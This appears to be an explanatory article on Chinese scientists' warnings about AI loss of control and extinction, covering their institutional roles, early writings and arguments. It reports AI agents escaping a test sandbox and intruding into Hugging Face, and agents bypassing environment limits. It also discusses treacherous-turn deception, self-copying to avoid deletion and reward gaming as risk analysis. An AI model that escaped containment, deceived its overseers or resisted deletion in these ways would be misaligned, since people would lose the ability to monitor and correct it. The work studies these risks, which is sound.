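# Chinese scientists' public warnings about AI extinction and loss-of-control risk

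## The scientists, the risks they name and their place in Chinese public life

Since 2023 a small group of senior Chinese scientists and policy scholars has warned in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause human extinction. They include a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, the heads of two state-backed laboratories, and a professor who advises China's cabinet. They disagree about what should be done, and other Chinese scientists of similar standing think the danger is exaggerated or manageable.

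*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to technical experts in the late 2010s. The concern became much more visible in May 2023, when Chinese academics and company leaders signed a one-sentence international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Chinese government's priority was, and largely still is, using AI to drive economic growth. Singer and colleagues describe the people who worry about catastrophe as a minority within Chinese AI policy, but an unusually well-connected one.

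### What the terms mean

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. Speakers often conflate the two, though either could happen without the other. For example, AI systems might permanently take over human decisions but leave humanity alive, or a terrorist might cause extinction with a pathogen designed by an obedient system.

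Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in practically all of them. Speakers often blur the line between the two. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, forecast in 2024 that within 20 years AI would be able to do whatever humans can do, orders of magnitude faster. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats this as a forecast of AGI, but such a machine would already be close to superintelligence.

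Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend and value. Most warnings about loss of control involve a misaligned system that pursues something its makers did not intend and is too capable for them to stop.

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, while loss of control can cause harm that nobody chose. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment during a safety test and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, discussed the episode on a panel in September, which the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao covered in *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*. He argued that a model with no malice may do damage simply to finish its task.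 The agents breached their limits without a human attacker behind them, but the episode fell well short of a lasting loss of control.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, separates deliberate misuse (*lanyong*) from accidents (*wuyong*) because the remedies differ. He recommends law and the pressure of public opinion to deal with misuse, and rigorous evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and remedial measures prepared in advance to deal with accidents. His category of accidents is broader than loss of control, since it would also include an operator's mistake with a harmless system.

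He also uses the word "control" more loosely than most of the people who fear extinction. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that builders cannot reliably steer their neural networks, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AI systems have permanently escaped human control.

Many warnings cover both loss of control and malicious use. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao said that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing, and that the cause might be the machine's own nature or malicious people. Xue Lan, the cabinet adviser, put malicious misuse first when he listed three risks of AI in January 2026 (China Daily, 2026). So not every Chinese remark about catastrophic AI is a warning about loss of control.

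### The people

Much of this discussion takes place among people connected to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue Lan directs its Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's *Academic Committee* lists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Bo, Gao Wen and Gong Ke as members, together with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long written on the control of AI. Yao is among the most outspoken of the Chinese scientists who warn of disaster, while Gao and Gong argue against slowing AI down. Most of these colleagues have known each other's views for years. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads another Tsinghua body, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and CISS's *Xue Lan* shows that Xue sits on its academic committee too.

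Xue has the closest formal tie to government. His official Tsinghua profile, Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) also listed the committee post in July 2026. Zeng Yi has belonged to the same committee since 2019, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list on the website of his research project. The list also includes work for UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The World Internet Conference (2025) identified Zeng as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).

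Gao Wen made his career in image processing and video coding, as City University of Macau's *Academician Gao Wen* records. Gong Ke is a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. When Lin and Chen interviewed him at the 2026 World AI Conference for *From digital to embodied intelligence*, he was executive president of an institute for AI development strategy. Both men spoke in Hong Kong in December 2026 at a forum that Tsinghua ran jointly with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore. 谢 (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, reported the opening on 2 December for the state news agency Xinhua. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, an article in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal that draws on the South China Morning Post, gives the posts they held that month.

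| Name | Post | Field | Official advisory role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) | Head of the College of AI and of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua | Computer science | None listed | Singer and colleagues, June 2025 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Academic committee, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | AI | None listed in China; senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* | Institute for AI International Governance; Singer and colleagues |
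| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of Beijing-AISI | Brain-inspired AI, AI ethics | National expert committee on AI governance; United Nations advisory body on AI | World Internet Conference, July 2025; BrainCog |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Public policy | Counsellor of the State Council; chair of the national expert committee on AI governance | Schwarzman College; Fudan University, July 2026 |
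| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; professor, Peking University | Computer science | None listed | Logogram |
| Zhou Bowen | Director and chief scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI | None listed | Logogram |
| Zhang Bo | Dean, Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua; chief scientist of the security company RealAI | AI, robotics | Formerly an expert for the state's "863" technology programme | Logogram |
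| Gao Wen | Director, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Computer vision, video coding | National strategic advisory committee on AI | Free Press Journal, December 2026 |
| Gong Ke | Executive director, Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies | Engineering | None listed | Free Press Journal, December 2026 |
| Fu Ying | Head of CISS, Tsinghua | Diplomacy | None listed; former vice minister of foreign affairs | Singer and colleagues, June 2025 |

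We can infer little about a person's influence from the lack of a committee seat. President Xi Jinping has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter, and Fu Ying spent her career in the government, while others advise it from outside.

### How expert advice reaches the state

Academics are among the main carriers of policy ideas into the Chinese government, and many advise senior leaders directly. They also depend on the state. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Chinese Communist Party officials, so university research tends to stay in line with what the state wants studied. The state also backs laboratories outside the universities, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 as a non-profit, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both train people and build models, and each is central to its city's AI industry. Huang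 Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who have warned about AI, belong to institutions that are helping to develop it with public support.

Rank also matters a good deal. Yao and Zhang Bo are academicians (members) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Gao Wen is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. ChinaTalk's *Where Does China Stand* explains that the Academy of Sciences also advises on science policy. One academician it introduces, an evolutionary biologist, has sat since March 2023 in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory assembly.

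The most formal channel is the expert committee attached to a ministry. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a strategic advisory committee to advise the government on AI plans and projects. According to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, its 27 members were 17 academicians, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. Gao Wen and Xue Lan were members, but Yao and Zhang Bo were not. One of the industry members described the job as giving the government strategic guidance, above all on developing China's AI industry, so safety was not its main focus. Murphy also found that state media had reported only two events attended by the whole committee, its launch and a work conference in February 2019. Membership confers standing, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how often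 members are asked for advice.

Other ministries have followed the same pattern. The Ministry of Education named an expert group on AI in 2018, and CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education* lists its members. In 2024 the industry ministry formed a 41-member committee on AI standards that covers risk management, among other subjects. According to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024), its members include managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, so companies help write the standards their own models will have to meet.

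The body most relevant to loss of control is the governance committee that Xue chairs and Zeng belongs to. It advises the science ministry, and in 2021 it produced ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Xue has since argued for what he calls "agile governance". In *Agile Governance*, he told Kuo that making thorough rules takes so long that the technology has changed by the time they are finished, so regulators should accept incomplete rules, move fast, and stop treating companies as the enemy. If the government works this way and expects to revise its rules, experts will have more than one chance to be heard, but so will companies that want to soften them.

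Above the ministries, the State Council has counsellors such as Xue, and the premier also hears invited experts in person. In January 2026 Premier Li Qiang held a meeting to hear opinions on the government's annual work report and the draft five-year plan. People's Daily Online's *新年最初の総理座談会に上場直後のAI関連企業CEOが出席* (2026) names the nine speakers, who included the founder of the AI company MiniMax, the president of Peking University and a badminton world champion. None of the ten people in the table was among them. The speaker closest to being an advocate for AI safety was probably Yu Xiaohui, whose China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tests models and belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

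Scholars can also publish proposals that nobody commissioned. In March 2024, for example, a group of experts released its own draft of an AI law, which had no official status. There are limits on what scholars may say in public, but according to Logogram they have considerable leeway on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled its view.

### Four positions and a reply

Chinese scientists who take the danger seriously have proposed four broad responses. The first is that nobody should build superintelligence until there is proof that it can be kept safe. The second is to set red lines, which forbid particular capabilities or behaviours whatever their benefits. The third is the AI-45° law, proposed by Zhou Bowen and his colleagues, under which safety should advance at the same rate as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The fourth is human-AI symbiosis.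 Zeng Yi hopes for a society in which humans, AI and other living beings coexist and adapt to one another, and he thinks a superintelligence would need a moral sense of its own to be safe.

Others reply that the danger is exaggerated, or that engineers and regulators can manage it as they have managed other dangers. Gao Wen told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount", and Gong Ke compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

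One scientist may hold several of these positions. Huang Tiejun signed a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a later interview he said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, which is closer to Zhou's view than to a pause, but he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the letter. Gao is usually counted among the critics and opposes curbs on AI progress as a whole, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Scientists who fear extinction could list both capabilities as red lines.

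## Chinese writing on superhuman AI before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2022

By 2015, Chinese scientists were already writing about machines that might escape human control, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. They wrote little on the subject, and parts of their work relied heavily on Western books. But two of them, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo, have continued to warn about AI, and a state academy funded the most detailed paper.

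### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

The subject reached the Chinese public partly through famous foreigners. Science and Technology Daily's *机器人“进化”卡在哪?* (2014), a feature on what was holding robots back, began with the physicist Stephen Hawking warning on American television that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. Early in 2015, a translation of the American blogger Tim Urban's long essay on the road to superintelligence spread on the messaging service WeChat. Urban relied on the idea of the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and transform society. He compared the arrival of superintelligence to an almighty god coming to earth, and asked whether the god would be kind.

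Wang Weilian (2015), then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论*, an article for the magazine of the China Computer Federation, whether singularity theory was science or junk science. He complained about hand-drawn charts with no real data behind them, and about ordinary readers being left to wonder whether humanity could do nothing but wait for death.

In January 2015, a few weeks before Urban's essay reached WeChat, Huang Tiejun published an article in China Reading Weekly asking whether humans could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to Logogram, he saw no fundamental barrier, because engineers could approximate the brain with either a physical device or a simulation. Copying the brain's functions would get them part of the way to a superbrain. Machines would also have growing stores of data to learn from and components that outperform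 neurons, and they could run continuously and work together in any number. Huang also expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement.

Because technology was progressing exponentially, Huang thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Logogram, writing after that date, leaves readers to judge whether he was right. His forecast for AGI has stayed close to 2045. The Future of Life Institute (2019), an American non-profit that works on AI risk, quotes a similar estimate from his response to an earlier open letter signed by Hawking and Elon Musk. He said AGI would arrive, "optimistically speaking", within 15 to 30 years.

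Huang's article is optimistic in tone. He hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people are, and that humanity could leave its physical limits behind and merge into the superbrain's evolution. He conceded that he might be too hopeful, and that nobody yet knew whether people would meet angels or devils. He closed with Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs doing. That reads more like encouragement to builders than a warning, so it is hard to count Huang, in 2015, among those who feared extinction.

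Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was blunter that year. He said that forecasts for the step from AGI to superintelligence ranged from two to 30 years. If people lost control, he thought, the loss would begin with AGI and become complete with superintelligence. Jiang had come to the question partly through science fiction, having just helped translate a collection of stories from the journal *Nature*.

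### Whether anyone should build it

Many Chinese scholars found such fears confused. Wenhui Daily (2017), a Shanghai newspaper, printed an exchange in which an engineer asked about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. The scholar Yu Hai replied that machines have intelligence without consciousness, and that Harari's prediction makes sense only if they have both. Yu did not claim to know whether engineers could one day give a machine a mind like ours, but he trusted future generations not to let their creation destroy them. His reassurance depended partly on restraint by the builders, which people who worry about competition between companies and countries doubt. When someone at the same event asked whether China was leading or following in AI, Wei Hui, one of the scientists taking part, answered in Wenhui Daily that China was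 only slightly behind the United States but short of original work.

In 2018 two computer scientists debated whether to pursue AGI, which Chinese writers usually called "strong AI" (*qiang rengong zhineng*). Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page essay in the China Computer Federation's magazine in January, and Huang replied in the next issue. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later summarised both positions. According to this summary, Zhou argued that mainstream researchers did not regard AGI as a goal and that nobody should actively work on it, while Huang argued that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nothing could halt the evolution of intelligence. Huang co-wrote the summary, so Zhou might have put his own case differently.

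Zhou's advice was stricter than most later Chinese proposals, which set conditions on AGI research but did not discourage it altogether. It was also easier to follow in 2018, when few laboratories were seriously trying to build AGI. Other scientists thought the question was remote. Zhang Bo wrote in 2018 that true AI was still very far off, and the mathematician Xu Zongben said in 2020 that it would take several decades.

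Senior figures were nonetheless interested in general AI. Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called the leap from narrow to general AI an inevitable trend. *China AI Brain Research*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, found Chinese scientists who believed that research combining AI with neuroscience might eventually produce AGI, though it found no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Almost all the Chinese scientists in the study agreed that safety would require international structures and agreements. They were also enthusiastic about the research, so their support for a safety agreement did not necessarily mean they wanted the research to stop.

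Philosophers and historians examined the dangers in more depth. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford graduate student who translated Chinese writing on AI, devoted an issue of his newsletter to an essay by Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In *Zhao Tingyang on the Risks of Superintelligence*, Ding recommended the essay as an important contribution on both near-term and long-term AI safety. He called Zhao "the Bostrom of China", after Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought these questions to a wide readership. Ding admitted that he had not previously heard of Zhao, which suggests that little of the Chinese discussion had reached English-speaking specialists.

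Two historians of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published papers on the risks of technology in the same journal issue in August 2020. In *人工智能风险研究*, Wang Yanyu (2020) argued that existing governance could do little to contain the future risks of AI, including strong AI, because ethical rules fail, companies do not police themselves and no area of innovation is treated as off limits. Wang wanted AI risk to become a specialised field of research. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, Liu Yidong (2020) wrote about dangerous technology in general, arguing that humanity's defences against it had serious gaps and that countries needed to turn from competition to cooperation. The paper's keywords include bottom-line thinking (*dixian siwei*), a Chinese political term for planning from the worst case and guarding a minimum that may not be breached.

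Yuan gave a Marxist reply in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, attributing both the benefits and the risks of AI to how people apply it, and therefore ultimately to a society's mode of production. If that is right, a different economic system would remove the danger. The argument works better for unemployment or surveillance than for loss of control, because a misaligned system might resist its operators under any form of ownership.

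Fang Binxing, who directed a national laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might evolve to need to defend a "right to survive" and be willing to harm people to do so. Wasil and Durgin (2024) translated the passage in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so their collection shows that the view existed but not how common it was. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, had noted in a 2019 white paper that autonomy might lead algorithms to improve themselves.

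### The 2021 paper on AGI security

The paper by Liu and colleagues was the most systematic of these efforts. It came from a project on the secure and independent development of AI that the Chinese Academy of Engineering launched in 2019. Huang is sixth of the seven authors, and Gao Wen, who now argues against slowing AI down, is last. We can't tell from the order of names how much Gao wrote, but he put his name to a paper that concludes that if an intelligence explosion (a runaway rise in ability once AI can improve itself) occurs, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

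The paper traces the danger to three sources, one of which is that people cannot interpret the models. If a machine diagnoses patients and nobody knows which factors it used, doctors can judge its reliability only from statistics, and they cannot tell whether something has interfered with its objective.

Another is that algorithms and hardware are unreliable. The examples are ordinary engineering failures, such as a European rocket that crashed because a number had more digits than its software could hold. Such failures can happen without AGI, but AGI would have the same weaknesses and could do more damage because of them.

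The remaining source, in the paper's terms, is the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness. People can control the system they first build, but that system may write the rules for its own development. After enough rounds of self-improvement, it would be beyond human understanding. Logogram points out that these three sources roughly match a Western classification of safety problems into assurance, robustness and specification. These concern, respectively, whether people can monitor a system, whether it copes with unusual conditions, and whether its designers gave it the right goal.

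The paper compares humans and AGI to an employer and an agent whose interests may differ. Perhaps its strongest argument is that, since an AGI could choose its strategy to suit the situation, good behaviour in early tests would not justify confidence in its later behaviour.

For the research stage, they recommend three strategies:

- Researchers should improve the theory behind AI and find ways to interpret models.
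- Designers should constrain the system's values. The authors expected the part of a system that learns values to be too complex to restrict directly, so they proposed writing explicit rules for the part that chooses actions. A monitor would interrupt any action that broke them.
- Industry should standardise model designs, training methods, datasets and security guarantees.

For the stage when AGI is in use, the paper adds measures against human misuse, ways to give AGI suitable motives and human values, international cooperation, and the training of specialists.

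Logogram argues that several of these proposals are incoherent. The paper proposes basing AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, and predicts that this will make it easier to interpret. But a general learning mechanism might well be more abstract and harder to interpret, and researchers cannot yet explain any significant mechanism inside a deep learning system. The paper uses "consciousness" in one place for something like the structure of human thought, which AGI should acquire, and elsewhere for the quality that makes AGI dangerous. It recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, then says a paragraph later that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and would require emulating an entire brain. Its conclusion advises that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which seems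 hard to reconcile with designing a system to learn how to learn.

Much of the paper's treatment of superintelligence comes from Bostrom, as its citations show. It borrows his idea of the "treacherous turn", when an AI that was obedient while weak stops obeying once it is strong. It also uses his list of four ways to select an AI's motives. Designers could specify rules or goals directly, limit the system's ambitions, start from an agent with acceptable motives and enhance it, or give the AI a procedure for working out its own norms. The warning about an AI that makes people smile by stimulating their muscles also comes from his book.

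The authors acknowledged that China lagged behind international work on AGI security, and that its universities and companies paid more attention to developing AGI than to making it safe. Their emphasis on neurocomputers was their own. These machines imitate the electrical pulses of the brain, and Huang had long studied them as a route to AGI. The plan for standards also draws little on Bostrom, though most of it would apply to any AI system.

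The paper seems to have had little immediate influence on other researchers. The journal's website lists 5,784 visits and no citations for it, though such counters often miss citations elsewhere. Wasil and Durgin later put the paper's sentence about catastrophe first in their list of Chinese statements.

### Zhang Bo on intelligence and control

Zhang Bo drew much less on the literature on superintelligence. His concern came from his account of AI's history, which he divides into three generations. In the first, programmers wrote knowledge down as symbols and rules, and the resulting systems were rigid and limited. Second-generation systems learn from data and can do far more, but they are brittle, hard to control and hard to explain. Zhang wants a third generation that would fix these faults by combining knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

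On this view, poor control is a defect of machines already in use. In his 2022 Wuzhen speech, Zhang admitted that this had surprised researchers, who had expected trouble only when robots approached human intelligence. He called the problem an immediate worry and pointed to biased algorithms and deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries of a person's face or voice. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Zhang's employer, RealAI, sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such defects. But the defects are real, and his classification of them does not depend on the company's products.

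Zhang also argues that people who want intelligent machines cannot demand complete obedience from them, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, third-generation systems could be more robust and easier to explain than today's, but none could be both highly intelligent and fully obedient. Better engineering may not remove this problem, and Zhang's argument does not assume an intelligence explosion.

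In 2022 Zhang also called for people from law and ethics to help govern AI, and said that they first had to settle what "moral" and "ethical" mean. He has since spoken more directly about superintelligence, saying that humans will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and that such machines need restriction and regulation. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness (*zhuguan yishi*), which Logogram takes to mean lasting goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. A machine might have all three without any inner experience, in which case it could be dangerous even if Yu Hai is right that machines lack consciousness.

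Zhang has also speculated that fully aligning language models with humans would mean giving them self-awareness (*ziwo yishi*), though he thinks this is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble ours. He used a different Chinese term in his warning about catastrophe, so the two remarks may not conflict. But if he means roughly the same thing by both terms, full alignment would require the property he considers most dangerous.

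## Why these scientists think humans could lose control of AI

Zhang Bo's claim that intelligent machines need some freedom explains why builders might get behaviour they did not want, but not why they could not then stop it. People would lose control only if they also failed to notice the behaviour in time or lacked the means to correct it, and if that failure lasted. Other Chinese scientists have argued for these further steps, but usually one at a time and often in a few sentences of a speech or interview.

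### Missing guarantees

Andrew Yao won the Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, a field where a claim about an algorithm normally comes with a proof. In July 2025 he said that AGI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms and is arriving faster than expected. Jin (2025) reported the interview for the business news service Yicai in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

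A sorting algorithm shows what he means by a guarantee. Its designer can state exactly what it must do, which is return the same items in order, and can prove that it does so for every possible list, including untried ones. Engineers don't write a large language model this way. They choose a structure and a training objective, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. They know how the finished model behaves mainly from testing it.

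Trials give a weaker kind of knowledge. If a model fails at a rate *p*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a failure rate of about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about 0.03% of the time, which still allows 300 failures in every million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their co-authors pointed out in 2021 that a system that can choose its strategy to suit the situation might break that assumption.

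Still, the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of danger. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody can prove that a human pilot will never crash. People accept such uncertainty because each failure is limited and they can learn from it. Andrew Yao's argument also needs the premise that an AGI failure might be too large or too lasting to learn from. The closest Yao comes to this premise in Jin's report is to say that several experts had argued that AI may become smarter than humans once AGI arrives and would then be difficult to control. He added that people everywhere could enjoy a better life if safety governance is done well, which is much milder than his remark about humanity's elimination a year earlier.

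At the 2024 conference where he made that remark, he also cited Alan Turing as saying that nobody can predict what machines will do, according to Sun (2024). Unpredictability alone is not very alarming either. A programmer cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but can predict that it will probably win. The worrying case is a misaligned system that is just as good at achieving its goals, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect misalignment.

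### Zeng Yi's appeal to Gödel and Turing

Zeng Yi suspects that the guarantee Andrew Yao describes as missing today will always be missing. At a panel that US senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill in April 2026, Zeng said that "mathematically provably 100% safe AI may not apply", citing the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In the same answer, Zeng said that "maybe" nobody can create a completely safe AI and then called this a scientific fact, so it is unclear how certain he is.

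The background is a project in the foundations of mathematics that the German mathematician David Hilbert pursued in the 1920s. He wanted a formal system that was complete (it could settle every mathematical statement), consistent (it never led to a contradiction) and decidable (a mechanical procedure could tell whether any given statement followed from the axioms). In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent system with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some statements unsettled and cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement, whether it follows from the axioms. Zeng's summary, that completeness, decidability and consistency do not hold, is a little loose, since Gödel did not show that mathematics contradicts itself.

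Turing's result carries over to safety fairly directly. He showed that no program can examine every other program and always answer correctly whether it will eventually stop. Now suppose an engineer had a perfect safety checker, which could tell for any program whether it would ever do some particular harm, such as deleting a hospital's records. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program Q, and build a new program that first runs Q in a sealed simulation and deletes the records if Q stops.
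2. The new program does harm exactly when Q stops.
3. So the safety checker, applied to the new program, would tell us whether Q stops.
4. Turing proved that no program can do this for every Q, so nobody can have the perfect safety checker.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

These results rule out a single method that gives the right answer about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. It is trivial to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Serious software can have proofs too, and in 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Engineers also do not need to judge every program, since they could refuse to run any that came without a proof. Zeng's conclusion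 would follow only if every useful AI system had to be one of the programs for which no proof is possible, and neither Gödel nor Turing showed that.

Current language models are in one respect easier to analyze than Turing's general case, because a model takes a fixed number of steps to compute each piece of text, so that computation always stops. An agent that runs for days, writing new programs and executing them, is closer to the general problem. But in both cases practical obstacles appear long before the mathematical one. There are far too many possible inputs to check, and nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a formal specification. Even a successful proof would rest on assumptions about the hardware and the world outside the machine.

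So the state of engineering, roughly as Andrew Yao described it, supports Zeng's view better than the theorems do. Zeng's practical advice was to maximise safety before moving to stronger systems, and this advice never depended on them. He also told the panel that there was no evidence or practical way to keep superintelligence "safe enough", a standard that doesn't require proof of 100% safety.

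### Andrew Yao's prediction that models will deceive

Andrew Yao's most quoted sentence on the subject is "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Sanders read it out at the April panel, according to an automatic transcript on FindTube. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on AI risk, also quotes it. The memo cites a report by Vanessa Cai in the South China Morning Post of 24 June 2025. Neither the memo nor Sanders names the event where Yao was speaking, so the newspaper report is the earliest source found.

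Both MIRI and Sanders also report Andrew Yao warning of "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. MIRI connects the phrase to his sentence about deception in its own words, while Sanders puts the two side by side. We can be fairly confident that Yao expects deception and takes existential risk seriously, but it is harder to establish from these quotations how he gets from one to the other. The timing suggests that he was thinking about alignment more generally. A month after the newspaper report, he and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met other scientists in Shanghai to discuss the risk of misaligned AI, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023.

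Whether the prediction is right depends partly on what counts as deception. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the subject, defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve some goal other than the truth. This requires neither consciousness nor malice, and by this definition some systems had already learned to deceive by 2023. The phrase "sufficiently intelligent" then looks misplaced, because fairly simple systems qualify. Andrew Yao probably meant something more serious, such as a model that hides its aims from the people responsible for it.

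That stronger prediction is more plausible as a claim about models' ability to deceive than about their inclination to do so. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, argues that the capacity to deceive grows as systems gain access and resources. But a system can become better at deceiving without doing it more often, so greater ability doesn't explain why a model would deceive at all. Training may give it a reason. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of false answers, so a model may learn to please its judges rather than be accurate. A misaligned system would also benefit from hiding its goals, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. These reasons make deception likely enough to plan for, but they don't establish that it will happen.

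Deception is central to the argument because developers rely on tests rather than proofs, and a deceptive model could pass those tests. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue* that agents from American and Chinese companies have already bypassed the limits of test environments, though that is not the same as lying to the people who set the limits.

A system might also weaken human oversight without lying. Andrew Yao discussed alignment with Stuart Russell at a Beijing conference in June 2023, and Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reported a warning that machines may try to change human behaviour. For example, a recommendation system could learn to earn a better score by making its users easier to please.

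### AI as a mirror of human wrongdoing

Zeng Yi thinks AI learns bad conduct from human data and reflects it back at people. Researchers at Beijing-AISI, which he heads, built a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench and identified 94 classes of threat. He told the April panel that every one of them has a counterpart in human society. He predicted that AI could use all the unsafe behaviour humans have ever shown, and said nobody had yet found it doing something people had not done first. Drawing on the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, he said there is no good or evil before training, but there is once human data comes in.

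The mapping's perfect score, 94 out of 94, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is hard to see what a failure would have looked like. People write the list of threats, and they name the items with words such as deception, manipulation and theft, which already describe human conduct. A class with no human counterpart would be hard even to name. A broad enough description will also fit almost anything. If an agent copied itself to thousands of servers to avoid deletion, we could file that under "fleeing" and count it as a match, even though no person has ever done it.

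Turning the mapping into evidence would take a more demanding study. The researchers would have to define a mismatch in advance, describe each behaviour in detail, and let people with no stake in the theory judge the matches. Even a good match would show only a resemblance. To test whether human data causes the behaviour, they could train one model on ordinary data and another on data without examples of, say, blackmail, and see whether the second still attempted it.

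Some older evidence suggests that AI can develop such behavior without learning it from people. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game using the score, with no human examples to copy. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points. People also exploit badly designed rules, so Zeng could still call this a "mirror" of human behavior, but the word would then mean only that the two are similar, not that the machine learned the behavior from us.

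If human data is the source of the danger, developers could reduce it by choosing data more carefully, and humanity could reduce it by behaving better. But if the danger comes from pursuing a poorly specified goal, a model trained only on examples of good behavior might still cause harm. Zeng's claim is most convincing for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about crime. It is a weaker forecast for systems that learn increasingly by trial and error.

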